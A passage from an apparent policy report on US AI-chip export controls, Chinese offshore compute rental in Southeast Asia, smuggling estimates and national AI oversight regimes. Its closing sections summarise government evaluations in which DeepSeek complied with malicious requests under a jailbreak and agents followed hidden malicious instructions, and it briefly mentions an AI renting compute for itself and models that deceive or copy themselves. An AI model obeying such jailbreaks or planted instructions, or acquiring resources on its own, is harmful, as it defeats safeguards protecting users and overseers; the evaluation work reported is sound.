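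But Beijing wanted its own chips long before October 2022. Its 2017 national AI plan named hardware as a weakness, Blablová and Rahman note, and large state subsidies followed. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington allowed. Washington agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, but China later barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, as *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes. When Washington decided to allow H200 sales that December, Chinese authorities asked companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reports.

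Beijing's policy may send some development abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. A company that obeyed both rules could not use its H200s anywhere, but it could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The American tiers would not be the only cause of that rental.

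These refusals do not show that the controls had no effect. A government that has seen Washington ban, allow and restrict chips several times has reason not to rely on the next permission. Xu told reporters that China would never accept others deciding whether it can get critical products, according to 凤凰网's *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (2026). On this view, the controls turned a long-standing ambition into a policy that continues even when they are relaxed. This view fits the timing well, but so does the simpler explanation that Beijing waited until Huawei's chips were good enough.

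The controls also include measures with opposite effects. Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China increases demand for Ascends, while keeping out lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory reduces how many Huawei can make. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Huawei is falling further behind because of export controls it has not overcome. CSIS and CFR can both be right, because CSIS is mainly describing the incentive to build a domestic industry, while CFR is describing how that industry has performed.

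Extra demand for Huawei's chips probably raises prices more than output for now. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the 910C had sold out, and Huawei can't make many more chips without more memory. If Washington and Beijing both freely allowed H200 sales in China tomorrow, Huawei might sell about as many Ascends as before, at lower prices. The effect on output should be larger over several years, because today's profits and orders pay for new factories.

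ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e inside China, half of it Chinese-made. Without the controls, the total could have been much larger, and the Chinese-made share would probably have been smaller, so the amount of Chinese-made compute is uncertain in that scenario. The table illustrates this uncertainty with a rough calculation that multiplies two invented totals by two invented shares.

| Total inside China without controls | Chinese-made at 5% | Chinese-made at 30% |
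|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million H100e | 90,000 | 540,000 |
| 3.6 million H100e | 180,000 | 1,080,000 |

The actual figure is 904,000 H100e. In three of the four cases, the controls increased the supply of Chinese chips, by 360,000 to 810,000 H100e. In the fourth, they reduced it, because Huawei would have grown faster with a big market, strong state support and free access to TSMC. A 5 percent share assumes that Beijing's industrial policy would have achieved almost nothing, so the estimates in that column are probably some way off. The controls most likely increased the stock of Chinese-made chips, but by less than the full 904,000.

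### Chinese chips abroad

Very few Huawei AI chips seem to have gone abroad, although critics of the AI Diffusion Rule predicted in 2025 that middle-tier countries would turn to Huawei. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in July 2025 Huawei was approaching buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand with offers in the low thousands of Ascend 910Bs. Three thousand 910Bs would equal about 1,000 H100e. The US later allowed the Emirati company G42 alone to buy almost 90 times that much computing power from Nvidia.

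By September 2026, Huawei had put its global AI chip rollout on hold because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Xu said a few countries with strong demand would get trials and small quantities. He did not name them, but Huawei had been exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets.

This is only a weak test of the critics' prediction, because the country caps never took effect, so few buyers had a reason to leave Nvidia, and Huawei had little to sell them. *Huawei Seeks AI Chip in Middle East* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) reports that American officials disagreed about how to respond to Huawei's early offers. Some wanted to approve Nvidia's Gulf deals quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers, while others thought Nvidia's dominance let Washington insist on stricter security conditions. The case for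 stricter conditions would weaken if Huawei ever had chips to spare.

Even then, American law would have some effect. Blablová and Rahman describe the US rules as effectively blacklisting the use of Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world. That threat matters little to a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips anyway, but a Malaysian data center with thousands of Nvidia chips and plans to buy more has much more to lose.

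Huawei has also offered foreign customers remote access to its CloudMatrix 384 system in China. A company in a middle-tier country could therefore train a model in China without importing chips, and this would not appear in shipping data. There are no public figures on how much foreign customers use the system.

### Models that need less compute

Developers can also make up for missing chips by training models that need fewer of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion for each token, and many Western commentators consider it close to the frontier. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used for training. Cunningham estimates that if the amount was the same as for LongCat, pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the 2025 threshold.

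A run of that size would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, or from 33 to 146 days depending on how efficiently the cluster ran. The same number of GB300s could finish it in about five days. The final run may also take a fifth or less of the compute a lab uses for experiments, failed attempts and later training. A lab with weaker chips can therefore reach the same result but will try fewer ideas on the way.

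The controls probably explain little of this saving, because developers everywhere want cheaper training and American labs with far more chips can use the same techniques. But some of LongCat's design looks like a response to scarcity, since Meituan arranged the model to suit chips with little memory.

Distillation also saves compute. A developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it benefits from computation that someone else paid for. It still needs chips for its own training, and copying answers is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. Chip controls can't stop a developer from collecting the answers, because that takes only an account with the stronger model's owner, or a downloaded copy if the weights are public. The company answering the questions is best placed to notice, wherever the developer's own chips are.

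## Before-and-after evidence: what changed when the rules changed

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on export controls, so the nearest substitute is to compare what companies did before and after the United States changed the rules. A company's customers, staff and power prices rarely change much within a few weeks. If Chinese developers start renting far more chips abroad just after the United States blocks sales of a chip to China, the block is therefore a plausible cause.

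The US government changed the relevant rules five times between April 2025 and November 2026. The location model, which compares the cost of training at home and offshore, gives a rough prediction for each change.

| Change | Chinese renting abroad | Smuggling into China |
|---|---|---|
| Block on H20 sales to China, April 2025 | More | More |
| End of the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | More | More |
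| Permission to sell H20s again, July 2025 | Less | Less |
| Case-by-case licenses for H200s, January 2026 | Less | Less |
| Licenses for large rentals and five more countries, November 2026 | Less | Unclear |

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule should have encouraged both activities, because the rule would have limited how many chips reached countries such as Malaysia. The effect of the November 2026 rule on smuggling is unclear, because tenants who lose their rented chips may turn to smugglers, but the rule also makes it harder to get chips into countries that smugglers have used.

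### Why the comparisons are hard to read

Companies often act before a rule takes effect. Buyers had four months' notice of the AI Diffusion Rule. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026, three months before the remote access rule, that a US agency was studying how Chinese AI companies rented chips overseas. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* appeared a few days before the rule. Anyone who reacted to such news changed the "before" figures. A rush of early orders can make the following months look like a collapse even if the year's total is unchanged.

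BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule about a month after it blocked the H20. Both decisions should have increased the renting of compute abroad, so data for the summer of 2025 can't separate their effects.

Booming demand is the largest problem for before-and-after comparisons. Global purchases of AI computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. The United States, which faces no tier, has tripled its AI-related imports since 2023, according to an Allianz Trade report cited by The Asset. So almost any country with new data centers would show a steep rise after almost any date. A rise is evidence of leakage only if it exceeds growth elsewhere or involves the companies that the rule affected.

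If orders surge and then slump, buyers probably just bought earlier than planned. If activity falls in one place and rises in another, it has probably moved. If there is no matching rise, the activity has shrunk or gone somewhere that nobody is counting.

### Malaysia before the AI Diffusion Rule

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to limit Malaysia's chip imports from May 15. Ali (2025), in *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*, gives monthly figures from the same Taiwanese trade data that differ slightly for March:

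| Month in 2025 | Malaysian imports from Taiwan |
|---|---|
| January | $1.12 billion |
| February | $0.63 billion |
| March | $1.96 billion |
| April | $2.74 billion |

The four months came to $6.45 billion, about a third more than in the whole of 2024.

General growth explains part of this. If the $402 million that Taiwan shipped in March 2024 had grown 2.5-fold in a year, as compute did worldwide, it would have reached about $1 billion in March 2025. That leaves nearly $0.9 billion unexplained. The true gap is probably larger, because a dollar buys more computing power each year, so spending grows more slowly than compute.

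A natural explanation is that companies rushed to buy chips before the deadline. Malaysia as a whole would have gained little by hurrying, because BIS planned to count shipments from January 13 toward the country cap, but an individual company could still gain by getting its chips before the cap filled. At $34,000 per chip, the cost of Megaspeed's imports, $6.45 billion would buy about 190,000 chips, almost four times the roughly 50,000 H100s in Malaysia's allowance through 2027.

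But not all of the money went on AI chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the customs category runs from cheap laptops to the most expensive AI servers. Some of the goods may have passed through Malaysia on their way to other countries. Importers also expected American tariffs on chips, which gave them a separate reason to buy early. The same exports had also soared in December 2023, just after BIS widened the chip controls and more than a year before it published the AI Diffusion Rule.

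Smugglers also faced pressure. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Washington wanted Malaysia to make sure servers with Nvidia chips reached their declared destinations, and that Malaysia's trade minister had formed a task force to tighten the rules for data centers. A buyer who planned to send chips on to China had good reason to do so before the task force acted.

Imports after BIS dropped the rule are the best test of whether buyers had only moved their orders forward. If they had, imports should have slumped and stayed low for a while. Ali calculates that Malaysia's imports from February to April 2025 equaled roughly 13 percent of Nvidia's sales. In the first four months of 2026, with no deadline ahead, Singapore and Malaysia together imported chips worth about 13 percent of Nvidia's sales, which were much larger by then. Malaysia's own share may have slipped a little, and imports may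 have dipped in mid-2025 before recovering, but the earlier surge did not simply reverse.

The deadline probably brought some orders forward, but much of the growth would have come without it. The chips went into a country that was about to face a cap, so the surge was not a move away from regulation. Some of the chips may have served Chinese developers who could not import them into China, but customs figures don't show who rents the chips after they arrive.

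### The H20 ban

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, and sales stopped until the government relented in July. The *Financial Times* later reported that smuggled chips worth more than $1 billion began entering China in that period, and that Chinese AI training began moving steadily to Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in smuggled hardware into about 24,000 chips with the computing power of 44,000 H100s. H20 sales had brought China the equivalent of about 224,000 H100s by April 2025. If Nvidia made those sales at an even pace over some 15 months, the three-month ban withheld the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s. Dividing the smuggled compute by the withheld compute gives a leakage rate of almost 100 percent.

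That rate is far too high, because it assumes that the ban caused all the smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 already implies about 40,000 H100e of smuggled compute per quarter. That is close to the newspaper's 44,000, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 2024 estimate includes an allowance for undetected smuggling and the newspaper's figure covers only what its reporters found. Epoch AI's quarterly figures can't show whether the ban increased smuggling either, because its model assumes that sellers could handle larger volumes during the ban.

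Demand for Nvidia's B200 could also explain the timing. The *Financial Times* found that the B200 had become the most sought-after smuggled chip. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, the diversion of B200s to China started in April 2025, the month the ban began. The B200 is much faster than the H20, and Chinese companies could not lawfully buy it, so it would have attracted smugglers whether or not the H20 was available. The ban probably added to the demand, but how much is unknown.

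The evidence on training is better because it concerns specific companies. TechSpot, summarizing the *Financial Times* report, says Alibaba and ByteDance moved some of the training for their latest language models to data centers in Singapore and Malaysia. According to the summary, people with direct knowledge described a steady shift since April. The companies rented from foreign operators. One data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best chips.

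DeepSeek is close to a control group for the developers that went abroad, because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans. It continued to train in China, as one would expect if developers go abroad because they lack chips at home, rather than for customers or electricity in Southeast Asia. But DeepSeek is only one company, and it was also working closely with Huawei, which gave it another reason to stay.

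The H20 was mainly useful for running finished models, so it is odd that banning it moved training abroad. Developers already had good reason to train on better chips abroad from late 2023, when the US blocked the H800. Without new H20s, companies may have had to use their older Nvidia chips to serve customers, leaving fewer in China for training. The ban may also have convinced them that any chip still on sale in China could suddenly become unavailable.

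ByteDance was renting in Malaysia before the H20 ban began, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 removed the main legal threat to large offshore clusters. The ban therefore seems to have sped up a move that was already under way.

Some demand stayed in China and moved to other chips. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's rise to the top of the Chinese market partly to the pause in Nvidia's official exports. A Chinese company that lost access to H20s could rent chips in Malaysia, buy smuggled ones or switch to Huawei's, and large companies may well have done more than one of these. Alibaba and ByteDance moved part of their training out of China. Of the four episodes, this one is the strongest evidence that a control moved the development of advanced models.

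### What happened when Washington loosened the rules

If access tiers cause leakage, removing them should reduce it. The changes after May 2025 don't test this cleanly because they removed two barriers, and the expected effects were opposite. Ending the AI Diffusion Rule made it easier to build data centers in the countries where Chinese developers rent, which should have drawn development offshore. Allowing sales of H20s and then H200s was meant to make chips easier to get in China, which should have kept development there.

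Chinese companies' use of offshore data centers grew. *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which reported that, by November 2026, industry leaders believed demand from Chinese companies could make Malaysia the world's second-ranked data center location, behind Virginia. ByteDance reportedly accounted for nearly 70 percent of business at DayOne, a Singapore-based operator with a large presence in Johor.

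Parekh also cites a former Biden administration official who argues that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule mattered more than any sale to China. The official says that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand imported about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. That would be about 2.4 million chips at $34,000 each. The rule's country caps would have allowed the three countries roughly 150,000 H100s in total through 2027, so nearly all of these chips could have come in only through companies that had passed an American security review.

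The $80 billion figure is hard to reconcile with other data, which show Singapore and Malaysia importing only about $13 to 15 billion worth of Nvidia chips in the first four months of the year. Imports may have accelerated sharply after that, Thailand accounts for some of the total, and trade figures can count the same server twice if it passes through Singapore on its way to Johor. Even half that amount would have far exceeded the caps.

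Demand from Chinese developers accounts for only part of the growth in Malaysia and Singapore. Some of it came at Hong Kong's expense and would have happened under any chip rule. The head of NTT's data center business told Asia Times that many customers in the region now prefer Southeast Asia to Hong Kong. American security concerns had led companies to route new undersea cables away from Hong Kong, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not officially offer their chatbots there.

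The evidence on smuggling is mixed. Epoch AI says that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025. This is the best sign that legal supply can replace illegal supply, but either of two other events that month could have made smugglers more cautious for a while. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* explains that Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. Nation Thailand's *US blocks AI chip access to China, warning sign for Thailand, Malaysia* (2025) reported that Washington was preparing new curbs on Malaysia and Thailand. Beijing then discouraged purchases of the H20, and Epoch AI does not know whether the illegal market recovered.

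Trade data for 2026 suggests that China imported AI servers through Malaysia and Indonesia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the average price of servers China imported from the two countries jumped that year to between $350,000 and $450,000, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. It estimates that this trade was worth $11 billion or more for the year. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips. If they were B200s, they would amount to around 500,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling in 2025.

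This conversion is rough. The customs category also covers servers that China may lawfully import, and Chinese import records don't show whether anyone had a license. But licensed H200s can't explain much of the total, because Nvidia sold less than $0.9 billion of them in the quarter to late July. Smuggling probably did not fall in 2026, though smuggled chips may still have become a smaller share of the world's chip supply, which had grown 2.5-fold.

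The looser rules had little chance to work because few legal chips reached China. Beijing steered companies toward Huawei and made H200s hard to import, and most of the H200s bound for China were reportedly still waiting in Hong Kong. Washington had not allowed sales of the best chips, the Blackwells. Chinese developers in 2026 therefore still had reasons to rent or smuggle chips.

Looser rules would not have helped every buyer either. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on a US blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Officials would have been very unlikely to give it a license under the January policy.

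Relaxing the rules for middle-tier countries while keeping Blackwells out of China thus coincided with more offshore development, as the location model predicts. Whether a large legal supply of good chips in China would bring that development home remains untested. The brief dip in smuggling in July 2025 is weak evidence that such a supply might bring some of it back.

### The November 2026 rule

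On November 12, 2026, four days before Washington announced the rule on remote access, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad because they feared a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead to tighter controls. A major Chinese cloud company had discussed securing capacity, others had contacted data center operators about reservations, and smaller labs were considering doing the same. The report, carried by AsiaOne, relies on three unnamed people and describes attempts to rent, not signed contracts.

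Reserving capacity early would not have helped for long. The rule also covers existing customers, so a Chinese company that signed a large contract in time would gain only about three months before its compute provider needed a license. Physical chips are a better hedge, because a smuggled chip already in Shenzhen keeps working even if U.S. rules change. Reuters reported that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted processors for the same reason, so some smuggling may have happened earlier than it otherwise would have.

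Suppliers reacted quickly once the rule was public. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported on November 17 that Nvidia had told customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients. Nine days later, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited a report that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that their orders would not arrive.

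Some sellers refused to supply smaller cloud companies that planned to rent any of the chips' capacity to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This went further than the law, which allows rentals of up to about 760 H100s without a license. Sellers that could lose access to Nvidia's chips have little reason to supply rentals close to that limit.

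After the rule, owners put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, many of them bought for data centers with Chinese tenants, and B300 rents fell about 7 percent in a month, Stan reports. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a short news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

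If those contracts resembled Tencent's in Osaka, which cost about $80,000 per chip for three years, $12.58 billion would cover about 157,000 B200s, equivalent to about 360,000 H100s. That is about a third of ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The contracts may have been quite different, and a delayed contract can still go ahead once the operator has a license.

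The rule was not the only cause, because Nvidia had started tightening before Washington did. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on November 7 that the company had told data center customers to reduce their dependence on Chinese business, and Parekh says the limits it set ranged from 30 to 49 percent. The month in which rents fell was also mostly over when the rule took effect. The halt in shipments may last only until Nvidia and its partners sort out the paperwork.

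Chinese companies' access to rented chips in Southeast Asia seems to have shrunk in the first weeks, but so did supply to everyone else in the four countries. A Malaysian bank that wanted its own servers also lost access to them. Whether the rule or Nvidia's caution was responsible, cutting off the bank does nothing to reduce risky development.

Some data centers may keep their chips and rent them to new customers. Stan reports that Asian data centers that had counted on Chinese customers are now courting American ones. If they succeed, Malaysia will have as much compute as before, and an analyst who counts chips by location will see no change. Owners who can't find new customers may sell their chips instead, and a large stock of unwanted B300s close to China is also an opportunity for smugglers.

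The two parts of the rule should have different effects on countries outside the five. A Japanese or Emirati company can import chips into India more easily than into Malaysia, so new data centers may go there. A Chinese developer gains much less by going to India, because the control on large rentals also applies there. Its remaining lawful options are small rentals, licensed ones and data centers in the United States, where Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build and use their own. A data center boom in India would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese development had moved there.

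SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run finished models abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Before the rule, they usually did the reverse, training on Nvidia chips offshore and serving their customers from China. The expected shift fits the rule's threshold, which restricts training more than use, and the location model's prediction for a control on offshore rental.

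## Comparing oversight: is the development that moved less monitored?

Some Chinese AI training moved to Malaysia and Singapore, and the November 2026 rule may now send part of it back. The US government can find out more about a large rented cluster in Malaysia than about the same cluster in China, so the first move was toward more US oversight. The location makes little difference to oversight of whether the models are safe, because Malaysia, China and the United States all let developers train a model without first showing that it is safe.

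### What five governments can see and require

The table compares formal powers as of late 2026.

| | United States | China | Malaysia | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of who uses large clusters | Licenses and reports for some sites abroad, no general duty on cloud companies | Broad power to demand company records | Approves sites, lacks full records of chip buyers | Approves sites, investigates false declarations | Few large sites, mostly with state-linked partners |
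| Duties to test models | Voluntary federal testing, some duties under state law | Security assessment before public launch, mainly of content | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary testing tools | Voluntary principles |
| Power to stop a training run or release | Export controls can block release to foreigners | Can block public services, strong informal power over companies | Over sites and electricity | Over sites and electricity | Strong in practice through state-linked owners |
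| Control over chip re-exports | License requirement follows the chip | Does not enforce US controls | Permit required since July 2025 | Strategic goods law and fraud charges | Own export law, plus US license conditions |

A government's formal powers can understate or overstate how much oversight it exercises. The Chinese government can pressure a company without citing any rule, while Malaysia struggles to enforce its permit requirement. The United Arab Emirates depends on US licenses for its chips, so some of the oversight there comes from the US government.

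### American testing and the June 2026 letter

The US government tests frontier models mainly by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examine their models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A June 2 executive order told officials to design a broader voluntary framework. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to trusted partners.

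The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether a participating company may also share its models with other governments, as Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

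By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that it could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used existing export control law to tell Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

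The legal basis was narrow. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, explains that the letter relied on rules about military-intelligence users and set no technical threshold for models. The letter covered any way of sending or taking the models abroad. It is unclear whether using a model through a website counts as taking it out of the country, though Anthropic evidently acted as if it did. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organizations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

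American officials can delay the release of an American model, by law or by pressure, but they have much less control over what happens before release. Export controls apply to transfers, and a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only inside its own American offices, with American staff, transfers nothing. A California law that took effect in January 2026 adds a little oversight at this stage. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it gives the state no power to approve or refuse a training run.

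### China's rules for public AI services

China has the most demanding testing requirement of the five, though it addresses a different danger. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, has registered several hundred services. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes government vetting of models in the United States, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what content those products may produce.

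A 2024 technical standard spells out the assessment. It lists 31 risks and requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or violations of people's rights. The standard mentions longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no pass mark for them, so a model could pass with excellent scores and still be very good at writing cyberattacks.

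The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public. A training run in Beijing or Johor therefore triggers no assessment until the company launches the model on the mainland. A developer that serves only foreign customers may never need one.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's controls cover chips that leave the country. Its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 lets the government require permits for goods with possible military uses, and in July 2025 the trade ministry applied it to American AI chips. Anyone exporting such chips or moving them through Malaysia must tell the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The act does not regulate what customers compute on chips that stay in Malaysia.

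Even for exports, the Malaysian government lacks basic information. On December 1, 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that the authorities had no proper record of who was buying chips in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He asked the United States for a list of the importers and asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips," according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). American officials should have at least part of that list, since exporters now have to apply for licenses or report their shipments. The United States has better customer records than Malaysia, though Malaysia has the power to enter the buildings.

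Malaysia can act against specific companies once they have been identified. In November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Malaysia then told the operators of all 117 of its approved data center projects not to host, rent to or do business with those companies, The News International reports. Malaysia is also investigating Megaspeed's local unit. A deputy minister promised to review chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

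But Johari also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data center tenants re-exporting chips and could not "simply accuse" anyone without shipping documents, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The minister was presumably talking only about tenants, since Malaysian customs had by then seized two shipments of servers. His position is reasonable for a prosecutor, but American officials trying to prevent diversion can expect Malaysia to mostly wait for evidence from someone else.

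Malaysia's government does not share the goal of keeping Chinese developers out. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the American rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and some of those data centers depend on Chinese tenants.

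Singapore has a similar policy but a stronger record of enforcement. A minister told parliament in February 2025 that the country had no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to respect them and would not tolerate deception. That month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use a batch of servers. Fraud law works well against false paperwork, but it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in its own name.

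On model safety, Singapore has a government AI safety institute and free software for testing models. Developers can choose whether to use either. Malaysia has relied on voluntary AI ethics guidelines while its government prepares legislation. A foreign developer that trains a model in either country and releases it elsewhere would have little reason to use Singapore's institute or software, or to follow Malaysia's guidelines.

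### Know-your-customer duties

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that companies renting out large amounts of compute should have to know who their customers are, as banks do. They would verify the identities of their biggest customers, keep records, and report those who matched a profile that the government considered high-risk. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to cut a customer off. Egan and Heim add that confirming a customer is a real legal entity would also stop an AI system from renting compute for itself.

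The duty would start at a certain number of operations, which cloud companies can estimate from their billing records without looking at the customer's data or model. For example, if a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days (1.44 million chip-hours) and runs them at 40 percent of peak speed, the chips perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same example shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. If the duty began at 10²⁶ operations, the American frontier line of 2025, that customer's computation would be about 50 times too small to trigger it. By Cunningham's rough estimate, the main training run of Kimi K3, the Chinese model closest to the frontier, would probably fall short too. A threshold high enough to leave ordinary customers alone can miss models that governments want to know about. Egan and Heim wanted officials to reassess the threshold regularly for that reason.

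In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned much of the idea into a draft regulation, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). It would have required American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer. If a provider learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates of the training, the type of chip and how the customer protected the model's weights.

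The draft would have covered some offshore sites. It applied to American companies and their foreign branches, and required them to impose the same duties on foreign resellers. It would probably have covered Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor. It would have covered Datasection, the Japanese company that rents chips to Tencent, only if Datasection was reselling an American company's service.

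The rule never took effect. The consultation closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the government as processing the responses. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the training reports were based on.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* placed a smaller duty on cloud companies, which had to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping a company from outside the top tier train a closed model above the frontier threshold. That duty is also gone. According to BIS, the January 2026 policy requires Chinese buyers of licensed H200s to use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely.

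Congress has considered further rules. A draft House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would make cloud companies verify foreign customers and find out whether certain foreign entities were training models in American data centers. Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, went to a Senate committee after the House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. IAPS warns that the Senate version covers only customers who rent bare machines, so a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed service, where the cloud company runs more of the software.

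For now, the November 2026 rule indirectly requires a data center owner to know who its Chinese customers are, because the owner cannot otherwise tell whether it needs a license. The rule does not require anyone to report what a customer trains.

### Tests and ratings of Chinese models

Oversight matters more if the development that moved is dangerous, and the best public evidence on that comes from tests of finished models.

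In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It downloaded the weights, ran the models itself and compared them with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

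These are large gaps, but CAISI's method probably makes the DeepSeek models look somewhat worse than they would in DeepSeek's own app, where the company can add filters. CAISI is also part of a department that promotes American AI, and it chose which American models to compare. An open model's safeguards offer limited protection in any case, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

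In the most recent government test, in July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined what Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot, can do as well as what it refuses. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On one benchmark, the model had to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

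The testers also gave Kimi K3 a simulated corporate network to break into, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show how those models would respond to an ordinary customer.

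The results suggest that the leading open Chinese model can help attackers, but less than the best American models can. They also show that American and British officials can test a Chinese model within about a week of its release, wherever its developer trained it, though the officials cannot require earlier access.

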